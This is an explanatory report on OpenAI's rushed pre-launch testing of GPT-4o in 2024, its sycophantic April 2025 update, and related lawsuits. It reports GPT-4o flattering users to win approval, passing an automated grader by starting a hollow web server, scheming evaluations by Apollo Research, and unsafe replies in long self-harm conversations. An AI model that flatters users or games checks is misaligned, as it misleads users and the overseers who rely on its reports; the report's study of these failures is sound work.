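# Internal warnings before OpenAI's GPT-4o launch and its April 2025 personality update

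## What were the two decisions, and how did OpenAI check a model before release?

GPT-4o is a language model from OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It was ChatGPT's default model for much of the time before GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. On two occasions eleven months apart, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o after people inside the company had raised concerns. According to press reports, staff complained about rushed safety tests before the 2024 launch. OpenAI says some of its expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off before a 2025 update.

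OpenAI launched GPT‑4o on 13 May 2024. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) described a model that accepted text, sound, images and video, though at first the public got only text and image input with written answers. OpenAI also published a risk scorecard with the announcement. The scorecard, dated 8 May, rated the model "medium" risk, the highest rating at which the company's rules allowed a release. That summer the Washington Post reported, in an article the Sun Journal also carried, that testers had compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week.

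OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI admitted in its 2 May post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that launching the update had been "the wrong call".

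### Building a chat model and changing it

In the first stage, pre-training, engineers feed the model an enormous amount of material and repeatedly adjust the model so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists web pages, computer code, mathematics, images, audio and video among the material used for GPT-4o. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no consistent way of talking to people.

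Post-training shapes how the model answers, and OpenAI described two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad set of ideal answers that people or existing models have written. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal can represent almost anything the company cares about, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it.

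The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In the simplest arrangement, an answer's total score is a weighted sum of its scores on each signal. In an invented example with two signals, a blunt, correct answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering, vaguer one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the blunt answer wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If accuracy carries 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.60, and training will push the model towards flattery although nobody asked for it. The April 2025 update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped to upset a balance of this kind.

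A company can repeat post-training without changing the product's name. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. Each involved new post-training, and often combined many small changes that engineers had tested separately. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six updates between August 2024 and 25 April 2025, presumably because one was too small to count as major. One of the six, in January 2025, extended the model's training data to June 2024 and increased its use of emoji. OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the August 2024 version, but that it could not tell them exactly how the answers differed because measuring such changes was still a research problem.

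OpenAI sold outside programmers access to "chatgpt-4o-latest", a label for whatever version ChatGPT was then using. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned in a blog post that it was risky to build software on, because the model behind the label tended to change without warning. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reported that OpenAI staff called the April 2025 update HH and the late-March version that replaced it GG. A test result for "GPT-4o" applies only to the version tested, so the May 2024 scorecard is not evidence about HH.

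### The checks before a release

OpenAI set out its checks in the post-mortem, as they stood in spring 2025. They differ mainly in who or what does the judging.

An offline evaluation is a test on fixed questions, run before any user sees the model. OpenAI had question sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treated the scores as a stand-in for usefulness. On a typical set, written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 89.4% of questions correctly, against 78.2% for its predecessor. The company added that such tests measure clinical knowledge, not how well the model performs in real medical work. Personality tests have the same limitation, and their questions are harder to write.

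Staff also talked to each new model at length, which they called a vibe check. The testers were experienced model designers, and OpenAI wanted them to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss. For example, a tester might describe a poor business plan and judge whether the reply was honest about it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check. The result was an opinion rather than a score, and OpenAI acknowledged that taste played a part.

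Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, test whether the model will do harm, mostly at the request of a malicious user, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. The results are given as rates. In one comparison in the system card, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers to written requests 95% of the time, and avoided refusing requests it should have answered 81% of the time. Developers report both figures because a model could avoid every unsafe answer by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

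In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the model misbehave so that the company finds the faults first. More than 70 outside experts had worked on GPT-4o by launch day, and more than 100 by August 2024. That month, OpenAI described four phases of this work between early March and late June, the later ones on the voice features it had held back in May. Some testers got the model to produce conspiracy theories and repeat false information aloud. Others worried that falsehoods would persuade more people if spoken in an expressive voice. Unlike a fixed set of questions, red teaming can find dangers that nobody had thought to write a test for. OpenAI used it for its most advanced models and for risky new product features, and a change of personality would not obviously count as either.

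Testing for catastrophic risk follows a written procedure, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, or kill or severely harm many people. Evaluators grade a model low, medium, high or critical in four categories:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
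- persuasion
- model autonomy, meaning the ability to act, acquire resources or copy itself without human help

OpenAI grades a model both before and after safety measures, and the worst category sets the overall grade. In biology, a model is "medium" if it gives meaningful help to experts who want to make a known threat, and "high" if it gives such help to anyone with basic training. For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 tasks from hacking contests, in which players hunt for text hidden in deliberately vulnerable systems. With ten attempts at each task, the model solved 19% of the high-school-level tasks, none at college level and 1% at professional level, and OpenAI graded its cybersecurity risk "low".

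None of the framework's four categories covers flattery. Persuasion is the closest, but its sample tests measure things like shifts in political opinion, donations to charity and success at phishing. A model could pass all of these tests while telling every user that their ideas were brilliant.

The last check is the A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use, such as how often people come back. It ran this test after the safety checks, which makes sense because an A/B test is already a small release. Users in the test judge the answers they happen to get, usually without looking for faults.

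The Model Spec is OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. It explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time of the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* call it a "living document", and OpenAI was still revising it in August 2026. A system card is a public report on a model's safety testing, which OpenAI writes for big launches. GPT-4o's appeared on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the public got the model. It described an early sign of trouble, with testers using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together". OpenAI said the matter needed more study. The April 2025 update came with only a short release note, which mentioned "subtle changes" to the way the model responds.

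The committee is OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on catastrophic risk and makes recommendations. OpenAI (2024) explained in a safety statement eight days after the GPT-4o launch that the company's leaders make the decisions.

### What OpenAI had promised by May 2024

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from OpenAI and six other companies. Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023) described them as meant to ensure that AI products are safe before release. In the text, published by the White House as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to red teaming by their own staff and by outsiders. The risks it lists include biological and chemical weapons, hacking, self-replication and societal risks such as bias. The companies also agreed to publish a report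 on every significant new model within the text's scope, including the safety evaluations and the limitations they found. OpenAI published the same text on its own site as *Moving AI governance forward*.

The commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant models more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on security policy, pointed out at the time that a model merely as capable as GPT-4 would not be covered. Whether GPT-4o was covered is therefore arguable, since OpenAI said that it only matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, though it did better in other languages, vision and audio. But OpenAI's launch announcement described the evaluation of GPT-4o as in line with the voluntary commitments, so it is fair to hold the launch to them. It is less clear that they covered the April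 2025 update, because a new personality for an existing model is not plainly a "new significant model" release.

The Preparedness Framework of 18 December 2023 went further, and OpenAI presented it as one way of meeting its July 2023 commitments. The company promised to deploy only models that scored medium or below after safety measures. It also promised to run evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled, and to have qualified outsiders audit the results. According to the Washington Post report, GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the framework. Neither the framework nor the White House text set a minimum time for testing or for the Safety Advisory Group to read the results, so a one-week test period broke no written rule on time.

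### Four grades of evidence

The evidence about the two decisions is of uneven quality, and it falls into four grades.

OpenAI's post-mortem is most credible where the company admits something against its own interest. OpenAI had no reason to invent expert testers whose doubts it had overridden. The post-mortem is weaker evidence on matters where the company comes off well, and in it OpenAI identifies the decision-makers only as "we".

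Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, and opposing lawyers can question them. But sworn testimony is still one person's memory, often of a dispute in which that person had taken a side.

The reliability of reporting from unnamed staff depends on how many people speak, how close they were to events and how the company replies. The Washington Post based its account of the pressure on the May 2024 tests on three unnamed people who feared retaliation. It also quoted an unnamed representative of the team that ran the tests, who agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but thought a week was sufficient. OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". Both sides accept that the tests took a week, but they disagree on whether that was enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's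 approval and some anonymously. They cite only one member of the Model Behavior team for the detail that the team thought HH felt off. That would be weak evidence on its own, but OpenAI had already admitted much the same thing in May 2025.

An allegation in a complaint is what a plaintiff's lawyers say they will prove. Until a court hears the evidence, it shows only that someone has made the claim. Eight US state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight complaints share the same counsel and contain large identical passages, so a claim that appears word for word in all eight is still one allegation.

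## How was GPT-4o tested before its launch in May 2024?

In April 2024 OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risk, realised it would have very little time to test GPT-4o. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the team did not yet have the final model. The fullest account of the following weeks is a July 2024 Washington Post report, republished in the Sun Journal. Much of its detail comes from an unnamed representative of the Preparedness team, who defended the tests but conceded a good deal about how the company had organised them.

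### From April to launch day

OpenAI seems to have chosen the launch date because of its rivalry with Google. *The Reason So Many Senior Executives Are Leaving OpenAI* (Seetharaman, 2024), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference and draw attention away from it. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), in Fortune, reported that OpenAI scheduled its event for 13 May because it knew that Google would present new AI features on 14 May and tease a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. OpenAI told Fortune that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with the Preparedness representative's account, in which leaders chose the date and the team then arranged the tests to fit.

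The representative said he had spoken in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed on what he called a "fallback plan". If tests of the final model revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The plan made it easier to act on a serious problem, because a tester who found one would have had to persuade the leaders only to swap one version for another, not to cancel a public event. But it also meant that the tests would probably determine only which version of GPT-4o the public got on 13 May, not whether it got one. And the plan could work only if somebody noticed the problem before launch day.

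A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that testing could start the moment the final model arrived. Some of the tests needed people, so the team arranged for human evaluators in different cities to stand ready. The representative put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

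The Washington Post reported that the tests then took place in a single week, despite complaints from employees. Seetharaman reported nine days, as did Kahn and colleagues. The figures may differ because the Post was describing the tests for catastrophic risk, while the other reporters wrote about safety testing in general. None of them gave a starting date.

According to Seetharaman, safety staff worked 20-hour days, and OpenAI had asked researchers for more comprehensive testing than it first planned. That request counts partly in the company's favour, but adding tests when the launch date is fixed leaves less time for each one. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the launch was "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards".

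Another of Fortune's sources said that safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time and that she told them the date could not change. She had sometimes delayed launches when safety teams asked, over the objections of commercial staff. Seetharaman reported that she had repeatedly put off search and voice products because she thought they were not ready. Her refusal in May was out of character, which suggests she either thought the risk was low or did not feel free to move the date. Neither article includes the claim, made later in lawsuits, that chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff.

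Before the tests started, OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the new model. One unnamed person complained to the Washington Post that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The invitation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies have to plan events in advance and, under the fallback plan, OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o in any case. But it does suggest that whoever sent the invitations did not think the tests were likely to stop the launch.

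### What the staff were complaining about

The same person said of the testing, "We basically failed at the process." According to the Washington Post, the staff expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new testing procedure as an afterthought. No one in the report claimed that leaders had ignored a danger that testers had found before the launch.

Hurrying a safety test is a problem even when you expect the model to pass, because the test is useful mainly when that expectation is wrong, and a hurried test is less likely to reveal the mistake. The staff were also thinking about precedent. OpenAI had published the Preparedness Framework only five months earlier, and if the company put a launch date ahead of the framework the first time it mattered, employees had reason to wonder whether it would follow the framework for a more dangerous model.

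OpenAI also has a reasonable defense. GPT-4o was about as good at English text and code as GPT-4 Turbo, which people had been using for months. A model probably needs less testing in areas where it has not improved on its predecessor. The Preparedness representative, who thought the "squeezed" week was enough, told the Washington Post that his team had the full support of top executives. He said, "I definitely don't think we skirted on" the tests. He also said that the arrangement was "just not the best way to do it", and that afterwards the team's view was "Let's not do it again."

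OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been "stressful for our teams". She pointed to extensive internal and external tests, and to the features OpenAI had held back so that safety work could continue. She also said that the company had committed to allowing more time in future, which suggests that it saw a problem with the timetable.

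The accounts conflict on whether the team finished the work. Seetharaman reported that staff had no time to double-check their results, and that the first results, based on incomplete data, indicated that GPT-4o was safe enough to deploy. Kahn and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its testing by launch day, although the safety team had preliminarily judged the model safe to launch. The team may have run every planned test but not finished checking the results, in which case the representative was right in a narrow sense. But if some of the data were still missing, as Seetharaman reported, the representative overstated how complete the tests were.

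Kahn and colleagues said they had independently confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline with multiple sources. That makes the story more credible, though the two publications may have spoken to some of the same people, and Fortune cited a single source for the nine days and the pleas to Murati. The reports agree that the safety team did not advise against the launch, which is the main point in OpenAI's favour, and that the team reached its view in a hurry.

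### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI documented the tests in its system card, which it published in August 2024, almost three months after the launch. On launch day the company had announced only that the model did not score above medium in any category of catastrophic risk. Millions of people were already using the model by the time outsiders could learn how OpenAI had reached that rating.

Much of the system card concerns spoken conversation, which the public did not yet have in May. OpenAI covered the text and image abilities partly in a footnote, where it wrote that it had found no risks beyond those it already described for GPT-4 and its image-reading version.

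The outside red teamers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages. In the first of four phases, 10 people tested an early version of the model that could handle only single exchanges of speech or text. In the second, 30 people tested a version with some safety measures in place. In the third, 65 people held longer conversations with release candidates, and in the fourth, 65 people talked to the model in real time through the voice mode in OpenAI's iPhone app. This work continued until about six weeks after the launch, so the card's total of more than 100 testers overstates how much outside testing took place before the launch.

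With more time to work on the voice features, OpenAI added safeguards. In rare cases the model had answered in an imitation of the user's voice, so OpenAI built a separate program that cuts off the output if it detects an unapproved voice. The company reported that this program caught every meaningful deviation in its internal tests. It also trained the model not to identify people from their voices, and the rate of correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. The public was not exposed to these faults in the meantime because OpenAI had held back the voice features. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted that summer that the company had postponed the voice function until the autumn for more safety tests. Held's point about the withheld features was therefore fair, but it does not answer the complaint about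 the text model released on 13 May.

The catastrophic-risk tests applied mostly to that text model. OpenAI wrote that it ran them throughout training, with "a final sweep before model launch". The week of testing that staff complained about was presumably this final sweep, so the team had some earlier results to compare with. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of "borderline medium" for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, biological and similar threats, and model autonomy. The persuasion rating made GPT-4o medium risk overall.

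To test for biological threats, OpenAI asked experts and novices questions about making a dangerous agent. It randomly assigned them to use only the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of the model trained not to refuse. OpenAI included the research version because a refusal doesn't show whether a model could help, and users sometimes find ways around refusals. The questions covered each stage from the first idea to the release of the agent, and OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biology in national security work. GPT-4o also scored 69% on a separate automated test of practical laboratory knowledge, in which OpenAI asked it each question ten times and took its most common answer.

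One task in the autonomy tests was to load another language model onto a rented cloud server and get it running. GPT-4o completed none of the full tasks in 100 trials, though it completed some of the individual steps. It also failed all ten attempts at a set of machine learning engineering tasks.

A few attempts passed the automatic grader, but people who read through them found that the model had not done the task. In one type of case, it had started a web server that looked right from the outside but had no language model behind it. Without the manual check, OpenAI would have overestimated what GPT-4o could do. A hurried team can overestimate or underestimate a model, and staff with no time to double-check would have had trouble catching either mistake.

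Two outside organisations also examined the model, but only after OpenAI had released the text version, so their findings could not have informed the decision to launch it. METR, which measures how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own, ran GPT-4o on 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. It found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research studies whether models could scheme, meaning trick the people overseeing them to reach a goal. It judged that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of doing so catastrophically, because the model could reason about other people's beliefs when answering questions but was poor at doing so during a task. Both findings support the staff who had expected GPT-4o to pass.

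### The dispute over persuasion

Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o was rated above low risk, and the most serious claim later made about the tests concerned this category. OpenAI had people read articles written by GPT-4o, or talk to a chatbot version of it, and measured how much their opinions changed on selected political topics. It compared the results with those for articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive than the human material overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. This put the text model just inside the medium risk range under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance.

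To test how persuasive the voice version was, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Recordings by GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 78% as much as recordings by humans, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. Both effects had almost disappeared when OpenAI surveyed people again a week later. OpenAI rated the voice version's persuasion risk as low.

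The press accounts describe a different result. Seetharaman reported that an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion. The team told senior executives and worked on a fix. Kahn and colleagues, citing a source, reported that a safety researcher had told coworkers the model might be a "high" risk, a rating that would have barred its release if it still applied after safety measures.

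OpenAI did not deny that such an analysis existed. It told both publications that a flaw in the method had produced the higher readings, and that it stood by the medium rating. It also told Fortune that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May. That is weak evidence about persuasion, because if a model shifted many people's opinions slightly, neither they nor OpenAI would be likely to notice.

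The system card and the press accounts therefore disagree about the risk, although both may be accurate about what staff measured. "Borderline medium" meant that GPT-4o was on the border between low and medium, and the later analysis put it almost a full grade higher. A difference that large suggests a different test or a serious error in one of the two analyses, rather than ordinary variation between runs of the same survey. Seetharaman described the internal standard as covering content that could lead people into dangerous or illegal behaviour, whereas the published tests concerned political opinions, so the two analyses may not have measured the same thing.

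It is impossible to tell who was right because OpenAI has not published the later analysis or explained the flaw. If the company knew of the problem by August, the system card would have been a natural place to explain it, but the card's section on persuasion does not mention a higher reading. It is also unclear why the team reportedly changed the model, since a false reading calls for a better test instead. The team may have begun working on the model before it discovered the flaw.

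Some employees told Seetharaman that with more time for testing they could have dealt with the problem before the model reached users. Their point holds even if OpenAI is right that the test was flawed, because the team could have used the time to find the mistake, and leaders would have known before the launch whether the model or the test was at fault. The episode shows a weakness in the fallback plan, which covered only problems that the team found in time. It doesn't show that leaders ignored a warning in May, because by every account the higher reading came after the launch.

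*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported on 16 April 2025 that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. Eight days later, the company began rolling out the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### The resignations around the launch

OpenAI announced on 14 May 2024, the day after the launch, that its co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever was leaving. Jan Leike followed within hours, Hetzner (2024) reported the next morning in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*. The two men had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. A separate group, the Preparedness team, ran the disputed tests.

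There is little evidence that either departure was a protest against the launch, despite the timing. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and had been absent from the company since Altman's return a few days later. According to Seetharaman, he had not publicly explained the circumstances of his departure by September 2024. She also reported that executives tried to persuade him to return in the weeks after he left, that he seriously considered it, and that OpenAI then withdrew the offer because it could not work out what his role would be. He probably would not have been so open to returning while OpenAI was still selling GPT-4o if he had resigned over it.

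Leike gave his reasons on 17 May, when he wrote on X that over "the past years" "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat ...". He said that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. His post is good evidence that a senior safety researcher thought the company put products first, which fits what staff later told the Washington Post. But he did not mention GPT-4o or its week of tests, so the post doesn't show what the testers did or found in May.

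William Saunders, a research engineer, left OpenAI in February 2024, three months before the launch, so he could not have seen the tests of the final GPT-4o from inside the company. The Washington Post reported that he said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. The Decoder quoted him as saying he "didn't want to end up working on the Titanic of AI". He is a named witness to similar pressure before GPT-4o, which makes it less likely that the pressure in May was an isolated case.

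In June 2024 several current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public about risks. The people who spoke to Kahn and colleagues asked to remain anonymous because they feared breaking such agreements. That is one reason most of what the public knows about the week of tests comes from anonymous sources.

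## What do the lawsuits say about the 2024 launch, and how much of it is supported?

A lawsuit might eventually show what happened inside OpenAI in May 2024 without relying on anonymous staff, because a court can order a company to hand over internal emails and make its executives testify under oath. The best-known case is Raine v. OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine, a California couple, sued the company and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 at age 16. He had used ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, at first for schoolwork. In October 2025, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC expanded their account in the *First Amended Complaint*.

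The Raines argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, that OpenAI failed to warn people about its dangers, and that the company was negligent. Under California's strict liability rules, a plaintiff must show that a product was defective and caused harm, but doesn't have to show that its maker was careless. The family could therefore win some claims without proving anything about the launch. The launch matters more to the negligence claims and to the case against Altman personally.

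### The launch as the Raines describe it

In the Raines' account, Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new version of Gemini on 14 May. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, but Altman moved the launch up to 13 May, and the company cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. When safety staff demanded more time for red teaming, "Altman personally overruled them". The Raines' lawyers also say that the launch drove out OpenAI's leading safety researchers and that the rush produced a contradictory Model Spec.

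The complaint opens with a standard statement that the Raines speak from personal knowledge about themselves and "upon information and belief" about everything else, which means they believe it is true but did not witness it. That includes the whole account of the launch. Only some of the claims in that account have a source.

| Claim | What the lawyers cite | What the evidence shows | What is still unsupported |
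|---|---|---|---|
| Altman moved the launch up to beat Google | Nothing | Seetharaman, and Kahn and colleagues, reported that OpenAI chose the date with Google's event in mind | That OpenAI had planned to launch later in 2024, and that Altman himself changed the date |
| OpenAI cut months of planned testing to one week | Unnamed "reports" | The Washington Post reported one week for the catastrophic-risk tests; the Wall Street Journal and Fortune reported nine days of safety testing | That OpenAI had planned months of testing for that period |
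| Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more red teaming | Nothing | A source told Kahn and colleagues that safety teams asked Mira Murati for more time and that she refused | Altman's part in the refusal |
| OpenAI planned a party before it knew the model was safe | A remark by an unnamed employee | The remark comes from the Washington Post report | That the company would have launched whatever the tests found |
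| The Preparedness team admitted that testing was "squeezed" | The team's own words | The words come from the same report, in which the team's representative also said that a week was enough | That the team thought the tests inadequate |
| The launch triggered an exodus of safety researchers | Two resignations and Jan Leike's public post | Leike described a long disagreement over priorities and did not mention GPT-4o | That the launch caused either resignation |
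| OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single prompts | The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 | In 2024, 65 outside testers held longer conversations with release candidates | That OpenAI did almost no testing of long conversations |
| OpenAI knew that its safeguards weaken in long conversations | An OpenAI blog post of 26 August 2025 | OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" | That it knew before the launch |

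The claim about months of testing is misleading even where it has a source. Even if the disputed week was too short, it was only the last stage of testing that had begun by early March 2024.

Elsewhere the lawyers place true statements where they look like evidence about the launch. They quote William Saunders on "rushed and not very solid" safety work just after describing the resignations, although he had left OpenAI three months before GPT-4o came out. They also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI wrote that about the April 2025 update, which it began rolling out 13 days after Adam Raine died.

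The lawyers could have made a stronger argument about outside checks. They write that the Preparedness Framework required third-party auditors for high-risk systems, but OpenAI can reply that it rated GPT-4o only medium risk. OpenAI had not limited its promise of outside audits to high-risk models, however, and METR and Apollo Research examined GPT-4o only after its public release.

### Did Altman overrule the safety staff?

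The most serious allegation about the launch, that Altman overruled the staff, has the least support. The lawyers cite no document, witness or article for it. In the next sentence they quote the employee who complained about the party, and a reader could easily take the quotation as support, but the employee did not mention Altman.

The press report closest to the allegation is Fortune's account of Murati's refusal. Murati worked for Altman and may have been passing on his decision, which would make the allegation roughly right. But Fortune did not report that she was, and she could have made the decision herself.

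The lawyers do not seem to know exactly who decided either. Besides Altman, they are suing up to ten unnamed employees and up to ten unnamed investors, whose names they plan to add once they learn them. They accuse the employees of overriding recommendations to delay the launch and the investors of pressing for an early release. The press reports describe safety staff asking for more time, which is different from recommending a delay after seeing the results.

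The lawyers also cite Altman's record. They quote Helen Toner, a member of the board that fired him in November 2023, who later accused him of withholding information from the board and in some cases lying to it. They also point to an April 2025 TED interview in which he said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". The interview shows that he believed in releasing models early, and Toner's account, if true, is a reason to doubt his word, but neither is evidence of what he told safety staff in May 2024.

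The claim that Altman personally overruled the testers is so far only an allegation. Stronger evidence would have to come from OpenAI's internal messages or from someone who was there. Witnesses in Musk v. Altman, a separate case, have testified about how OpenAI's leaders treated safety reviews, but how Altman handled another release cannot prove what he did before the GPT-4o launch.

### The same story in other suits

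Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, four by relatives of people who had died and three by living users. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represent the plaintiffs, asked the state's courts to handle these cases together with Raine. A San Francisco Superior Court judge agreed in *Order Re* (2026).

In their petition, the lawyers wrote that the plaintiffs in all eight cases accuse OpenAI of distributing ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". This is the most general version of the launch story, and it doesn't mention Google or Altman's intervention. The petition also lists features that supposedly made users dependent on ChatGPT, such as its memory and constant availability. More than 30 consecutive words of this list also appear in the Raine complaint, although different law firms wrote the two documents.

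Such copying is normal when many plaintiffs sue over the same product. It adds no evidence about May 2024, because the new plaintiffs know what ChatGPT wrote to them or their relatives but have no more direct knowledge of OpenAI's launch meetings than the Raines had.

In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* described the case as part of mounting litigation over claims that ChatGPT encourages or helps people to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These cases may add to the evidence about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but only internal documents or staff testimony would shed more light on the launch.

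### Would more testing have protected distressed users?

To connect their son's death to a rushed launch, the Raines would have to prove that OpenAI rushed it, that fuller testing would have revealed the danger, and that OpenAI would then have done something effective about it.

The tests that staff complained about were for catastrophic risk, which makes this difficult. OpenAI would have learned nothing about how GPT-4o talked to a depressed teenager from another month of hacking tasks. Persuasion is a partial exception, because the disputed later analysis that Seetharaman reported may have covered content that leads people into dangerous behaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that analysis had any bearing on self-harm without seeing it.

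The family's best reply concerns a different kind of test, which checks whether OpenAI's models give unsafe answers to messages about self-harm. Citing the GPT-5 system card, the lawyers point out that GPT-4o scored 100% when testers sent one message at a time, but 73.5% on requests for self-harm instructions in longer conversations. They argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations and then tested it mostly on short ones, which created an "illusion of perfect safety scores".

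The same two figures appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a report on two other models that the company published that month. For each test, OpenAI gave the model a set of prompts or conversations and had another language model judge whether each reply broke OpenAI's safety policy. The score is the share of replies judged not to break it. The harder set separates users' statements that they intend to hurt themselves from requests for self-harm instructions, while the standard set combines them.

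| Model | Standard set, self-harm | Harder set, intent | Harder set, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 86.2% | 90.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

The figures support the lawyers on an important point. A model with a perfect score on the standard test still gave unsafe replies to about a quarter of the harder requests for instructions. OpenAI acknowledged that its recent models scored too well on the standard test for it to remain a useful measure of progress. If GPT-4o did equally well on a similar test in May 2024, another month of running that test would have produced the same reassuring result.

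However, the two tests differ in difficulty as well as conversation length. OpenAI deliberately made the second set harder and expected lower scores, and all four models did worse on it. GPT-4o's score on instructions was about 26 points lower than on the standard set, while the other three models lost 8 to 10 points, so difficulty alone does not explain its result. But the other three are newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The lawyers chose the worse of GPT-4o's two results. On users who expressed an intention to hurt themselves, it did almost as well as o4-mini.

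It is also unclear which version of GPT-4o OpenAI tested. The card gives only the name, which had covered several versions by August 2025. OpenAI wrote in the system card for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that its scores for older models come from their latest versions. If it did the same in August 2025, 73.5% is not the score of the model launched in May 2024. It might be the score of the March 2025 version, which OpenAI had restored after withdrawing the April update. Adam Raine would have used that version in the last weeks of his life, which would make the figure more relevant to his death and less relevant to the launch.

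A bigger problem with the argument about time is that OpenAI introduced the harder set in 2025, so nobody could have run it in the disputed week. Some of the most relevant tests, for mental health and for emotional reliance on the chatbot, came even later. OpenAI included them in its report on how an updated GPT-5 handled sensitive conversations, and noted that neither had been available when it launched the August 2025 version. When tested afterwards, that version gave acceptable answers 27.3% of the time on mental health and 50.7% on emotional reliance, compared with 92.6% and 97.6% for the 3 October version.

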